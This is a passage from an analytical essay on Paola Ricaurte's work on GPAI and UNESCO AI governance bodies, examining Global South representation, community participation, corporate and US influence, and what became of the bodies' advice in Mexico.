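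A government that prefers technical standards for bias could use these gaps to make a serious objection. It could set a maximum difference between the error rates for women and men, require every supplier to test for it, and refuse to buy any system that failed. The rule would be relatively cheap, apply equally to all suppliers, and not require officials to decide who truly represents a community. A small ministry with two AI specialists might manage this but would struggle with eight steps and 14 recommendations. Consultation also takes time, during which a biased system might harm people.

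The team could accept such a standard, since its own plan includes bias tests and audits, but argue that the standard leaves important choices to whoever writes it. These include which groups to compare, which errors matter most and whether the agency should use the system at all. The people affected may know things about these questions that engineers do not. In the benefits example, the software would pass the test while more than half of the qualified women went without the money.

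This answer is a convincing case against relying on technical standards alone, but it does not show that a ministry must do everything at once. A ministry with little money could reasonably begin with bias tests, a right to information and easier rules of proof, and add the more expensive forms of participation for systems that decide on benefits, policing or migration. Even the bias tests would require part of Ricaurte's programme, because auditors would need permission to process data on disability to compare error rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants.

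## How she judges these bodies, and what the record shows

Ricaurte has kept her seats on expert bodies while criticising the system they belong to. Her criticism that the Global South has too few seats is the easiest to check.

### Who has a seat

Ricaurte thinks poorer countries are so underrepresented that the countries that build and control AI always set the agenda, according to *What's Reflected Online Is Not a Mirror of Who We Are*, a TecScience profile based on an interview. She said that generally "it's the United States calling the shots". According to the profile, Mexico was the only Global South country in GPAI when she joined in 2020, and Brazil and Argentina joined later.

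The claim about Mexico is wrong. GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) shows that India was also a founder. The sentence is the interviewer's and not a quotation, so the mistake may not be Ricaurte's. She may have said that Mexico was the only founder from Latin America, which is true. But India is a large omission, since it had more people than all the other founding members combined.

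Even counting India, only two of the 14 founding countries were in the Global South, and none of the 14 was in Africa. The fifteenth founder was the European Union. The Responsible AI group, which Ricaurte later joined, had a similar balance. The country totals in the table come from GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) and the group's 2022 report.

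| Responsible AI Working Group | November 2020 | November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 30 | 64 |
| Countries | 17 | 25 |
| From Argentina | 1 | 1 |
| From Brazil | 0 | 1 |
| From India | 2 | 5 |
| From Mexico | 2 | 3 |
| Global South total | 5 (17%) | 10 (16%) |
| From the United States | 3 (10%) | 5 (8%) |
| Women | 40% | 40% |

The 2022 figures are slightly uncertain because the list of names has one more Brazilian and one more Indian expert than the country totals. Using the list would give 12 experts from the Global South, or 19%. On either count, the group more than doubled in size while the Global South's share hardly changed. In both years, the group wrote that it needed more members from the Global South.

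In 2023 the group had 45 experts, including two observers, from 26 countries. Only 31% were women, although the group was running its project on gender equality at the time and had promised in both earlier reports to raise the figure above 40%.

So Ricaurte is right about the seats. It is harder to establish whether the countries that build AI also set GPAI's agenda. Americans were a small minority in this group, and in 2022 India had as many experts as the United States. Leadership was more lopsided. GPAI listed only one of the group's nine project leaders that year under a Global South country: Margarita Sordo, who was listed under Mexico but worked at a Harvard teaching hospital.

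By then, however, GPAI's council of ministers had made human rights, with a focus on gender equality, one of its three priorities. None of the group's four projects in 2022 was about gender, and the project Ricaurte co-led filled that gap. Her subject therefore reached the agenda with the support of mostly rich governments.

India's turn as host is further evidence against the word "always". At the 2023 summit, all 29 members adopted the New Delhi declaration, and the Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar presented it as a way to bring the benefits of AI to every country, including those of the Global South, according to *GPAI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration*. But a host can influence the wording of a declaration without gaining much control over the technology. India also has a large technology industry, and its government's priorities may have little in common with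 those of a Mexican village short of water.

Other groups in the region still make the same complaint about representation. A Latin American position paper published by Globethics (2026) describes representation in the bodies that set technical standards as "still scarce" and puts the region's share of world investment in AI at barely 1.12%. In its *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (2026), the digital rights group Derechos Digitales asked for Global South underrepresentation to be a main theme of a new international dialogue. The group ran consultations for Ricaurte's GPAI project, so it is not an entirely independent source.

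### Whether the people most affected have a say

More seats for Mexico would not necessarily give more influence to the Mexicans whom AI affects most. In her best-known statement on this, which Irais (2025) quotes from *Time*, Ricaurte says that nobody can develop policy without working with those communities.

Taken literally, this is false, because governments write policy without such communities all the time. She presumably means that they cannot write good or legitimate policy that way. The stronger argument for this is that people who share a water supply with a data centre, for example, have a strong reason to find out how much it will use, while an official who wants the investment has a reason not to ask. In July 2026 the Berkman Klein Center's *Global fight against technocolonialism* quoted her on the data centres that large technology companies are building in Mexico. She said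 the public does not know how much water or energy they use, that the government helped the companies obtain free land, and that nobody required an environmental impact assessment. Indigenous people and activists in the state of Querétaro are resisting the projects.

GPAI's experts were a poor substitute for such people. In 2020, 63% of the Responsible AI group came from universities and 13% from non-profit organisations. By 2022 civil society's share had improved to 25%, but 65% of the group still came from science.

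Governments also nominated many of the experts, which creates a problem for Ricaurte's position. In *Digital Tribulations 15*, a 2026 interview published by the Institute of Network Cultures, she argued that Indigenous peoples' claims to self-determination conflict with the Mexican state's idea of national sovereignty. She said that many of them do not consider themselves Mexican, and that the state "runs over" movements that do not fit national policy. If so, a seat that the Mexican government fills may strengthen the state against these communities. She called the conflict very difficult to solve and did not say how an international body could choose between self-determination and national sovereignty.

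She says more about what communities can do for themselves. In Oaxaca, Indigenous peoples run their own mobile phone and internet services. Campaigners hoped that a 2014 telecommunications reform would support such networks, but she said it continued to favour companies and that a new law in 2025 made no substantial difference. When her feminist AI network invited proposals in October 2025, it received 129 and could fund seven. The applicants included Indigenous groups, disabled people and collectives of trans sex workers. The number of proposals shows that people outside the industry have ideas and want funding, but it is little evidence of how well the resulting tools would work.

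Ricaurte wants more than consultation. In a September 2024 interview with El Cronista, she argued for smaller, local systems and for community governance, in which local people have a voice in developing the technology. UNESCO and GPAI can recommend these changes, but neither has the power to give communities control of their data or water.

### Companies, the United States and voluntary advice

Since 2024 Ricaurte has spoken more and more about who owns the technology. In October 2024 she told *El País* that "there are very few leaders who are controlling the [AI] debate" and that they do so in their own favour (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Paola Ricaurte, researcher*). At a Vatican conference in June 2026 she said that a handful of corporations control every stage of making AI, and she called global AI governance undemocratic (González, 2026).

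In the 2026 interview she went further, saying that only two countries, which she did not name, control the whole chain of production. She said Europe passes regulations but still depends on American technology, while the United States imposes its will through weapons, tariffs, trade policy and investment. In her view, a Latin American state cannot offset this alone. She described an Amazon conference where the company offered its services as a way for countries to become technologically sovereign, though they would then depend on Amazon.

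Good evidence supports the political part of this. Coda Story quotes a post in which Donald Trump told countries that regulate or tax American technology companies to "consider the consequences", and reports that within a year his envoys had forced dozens of governments to weaken or shelve rules. Companies also press legislators directly. In an episode on a lobbying network in Latin America, El hilo (2025) played an interview with the Colombian congresswoman Olga Lucía Velásquez, co-author of a mental health bill. She said the Senate had removed penalties for harmful content, arguing that they threatened free expression. Some senators may have believed this, but the companies got the result they wanted.

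If Ricaurte is right, even a government that wants to follow UNESCO's voluntary Recommendation might be unable to, and better drafting cannot fix that. Suppose a small country decides to require an impact assessment for every AI system its ministries buy, but its only large supplier refuses and Washington threatens a tariff. Quoting the Recommendation would not give the country another supplier or make up for its lost exports.

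A binding treaty would not supply these things either. Its main advantage would be that every signatory had the same rule, so the supplier could not simply favour a more permissive neighbour. Twenty governments that adopted the rule voluntarily and stuck to it would get much of the same protection. That protection depends on governments acting together, which Ricaurte calls for when she says Latin America needs a shared regional vision. She also considers this unlikely for now, given the strength of the right and of authoritarian governments in the region.

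The United States was not a member of UNESCO in November 2021, so it was not among the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. Its departure may make agreement easier for the remaining members, but UNESCO will have even less influence over the government that Ricaurte considers the most powerful in this field.

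Her argument is weaker where a policy does not depend on foreign infrastructure. A country that cannot make advanced chips or replace the American cloud companies can still change its rules of evidence in discrimination cases. Brazil built PIX, a public system for instant payments, which Ricaurte herself called a very intelligent move.

### What happened to the advice

Ricaurte co-led the gender equality report, which GPAI's experts planned before the merger with the OECD in mid-2024 and published that November. The OECD keeps it in an archive on its page for the *Working Group on Responsible AI*, with a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve the 2024 reports and that readers should not take them as the members' position.

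The notice made only a limited difference, because GPAI's earlier reports had carried a disclaimer too. Government approval would have given the report more authority in ministries, but governments would probably have wanted changes first. UNESCO's experts lost their strongest language on monopolies this way. Ricaurte's team could call for "data and knowledge sovereignty" partly because no government had to agree.

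The OECD describes the work of GPAI's Responsible AI group on social media as influential in the development of the European Union's AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries agreed principles for advanced AI. The OECD is assessing its own experts, so this claim deserves some caution. But if it is even roughly correct, unofficial advice can affect binding rules. It probably helped that the European Union was already writing a law and that the group had specific proposals, such as requiring companies, before releasing a model, to provide a way to detect its output.

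The OECD makes no similar claim for the gender report, and no government is on record as basing a law or policy on it. The report is available in English, French and Spanish, so language should not be an obstacle for officials in Latin America. It has been out for only two years, and a discrimination law can easily take longer than that. But a government that had used the report would have little reason not to say so.

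Mexico is the best place to look for effects, because UNESCO assessed its readiness, its government nominated Ricaurte to GPAI, and she and eight colleagues wrote a plan for the country. They had some access to officials. In the acknowledgements, they thank an ambassador for helping to organise forums where they could present their GPAI work.

Some of what they wanted has since happened. They had asked for public investment in computing capacity, and the government is now building a supercomputer called Coatlicue. In January 2026 the science ministry and the digital agency issued the Chapultepec Principles on AI. But Ricaurte describes the supercomputer as part of President Claudia Sheinbaum's own policy of technological sovereignty and does not claim credit for it. She also says it still relies on American technology.

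There is clearer evidence that officials saw UNESCO's assessment. A presentation from a 2025 government forum, on the website of the science ministry, Secihti, includes the assessment and its roadmap and mentions the new digital agency and science ministry, though nothing shows that the advice caused officials to create either institution. The assessment also called for a legal framework, but according to Ricaurte, Mexico still had no specific regulation for AI or data centres in 2026. If she is right that nobody required environmental assessments for the data centres, Mexico is also not following paragraph 84 of the Recommendation, almost five years after UNESCO's members adopted it.

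### Whether taking part changes anything

Defenders of these bodies can point out that the Mexican case would be harder to make without them. Because Mexico belongs to UNESCO, a campaigner in Querétaro can cite paragraph 84 and ask officials why they have not followed it. Nobody can force the officials to comply, but they cannot easily dismiss the standard as a foreign idea. A small ministry can also use the common text instead of inventing its own definitions and tests.

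The bodies can also give outsiders contacts and money. In *Driving the Future of Work in Mexico through Artificial Intelligence*, the blogger littlesaiph (2024), a fellow Mexican nominee to the Future of Work group, called the experience "enriching and transformative" and reported securing €20,000 for internships on AI for workers. GPAI gave Ricaurte a way to hold consultations in many countries and publish the results where officials might look.

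The opposing argument is that such bodies gain more from critics' participation than the critics do. A government can nominate a well-known opponent of the AI industry, thank her for a report and carry on buying the same systems. Her name makes the process look open, and the report's disclaimer means that nobody has to act on it. GPAI's record fits this argument, since the proportion of women among its own members fell while it was studying gender equality.

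Ricaurte's academic work strengthens the objection. She argues in her 2022 article *Ethics for the majority world* and elsewhere that AI sustains colonial and patriarchal power. If she is right, a committee that recommends fairer systems without addressing who owns them would do little to weaken that power.

But this does not prove that taking part makes things worse. That would require evidence that governments used the experts' names to resist stronger rules, or that campaigners would have achieved more by spending the same time elsewhere. There is no clear example of either in Ricaurte's case. The governments that weakened their technology rules did so under American pressure and did not need a GPAI report to justify it. The Mexican experts also used their position to publish demands that went well beyond UNESCO's text.

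Ricaurte has not said publicly whether she thinks her work for UNESCO and GPAI was worth the effort. The Harvard centre's 2026 profile, *Paola Ricaurte Quijano*, still lists her on both organisations' expert bodies. She continues to call for strict regulation and wants public policy to support the kind of community technology her network funds. She values community projects more highly than the Mexican state's version of technological sovereignty, but that judgement is about Mexico and doesn't imply that she rejects UNESCO.

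Meanwhile, she has also worked on organisations that do not depend on a government's nomination. In 2026, with support from the foundation Luminate, she launched the Latin America Data Center Observatory, which brings together academics, activists, artists and local communities to document how data centres affect people and the environment across the region.
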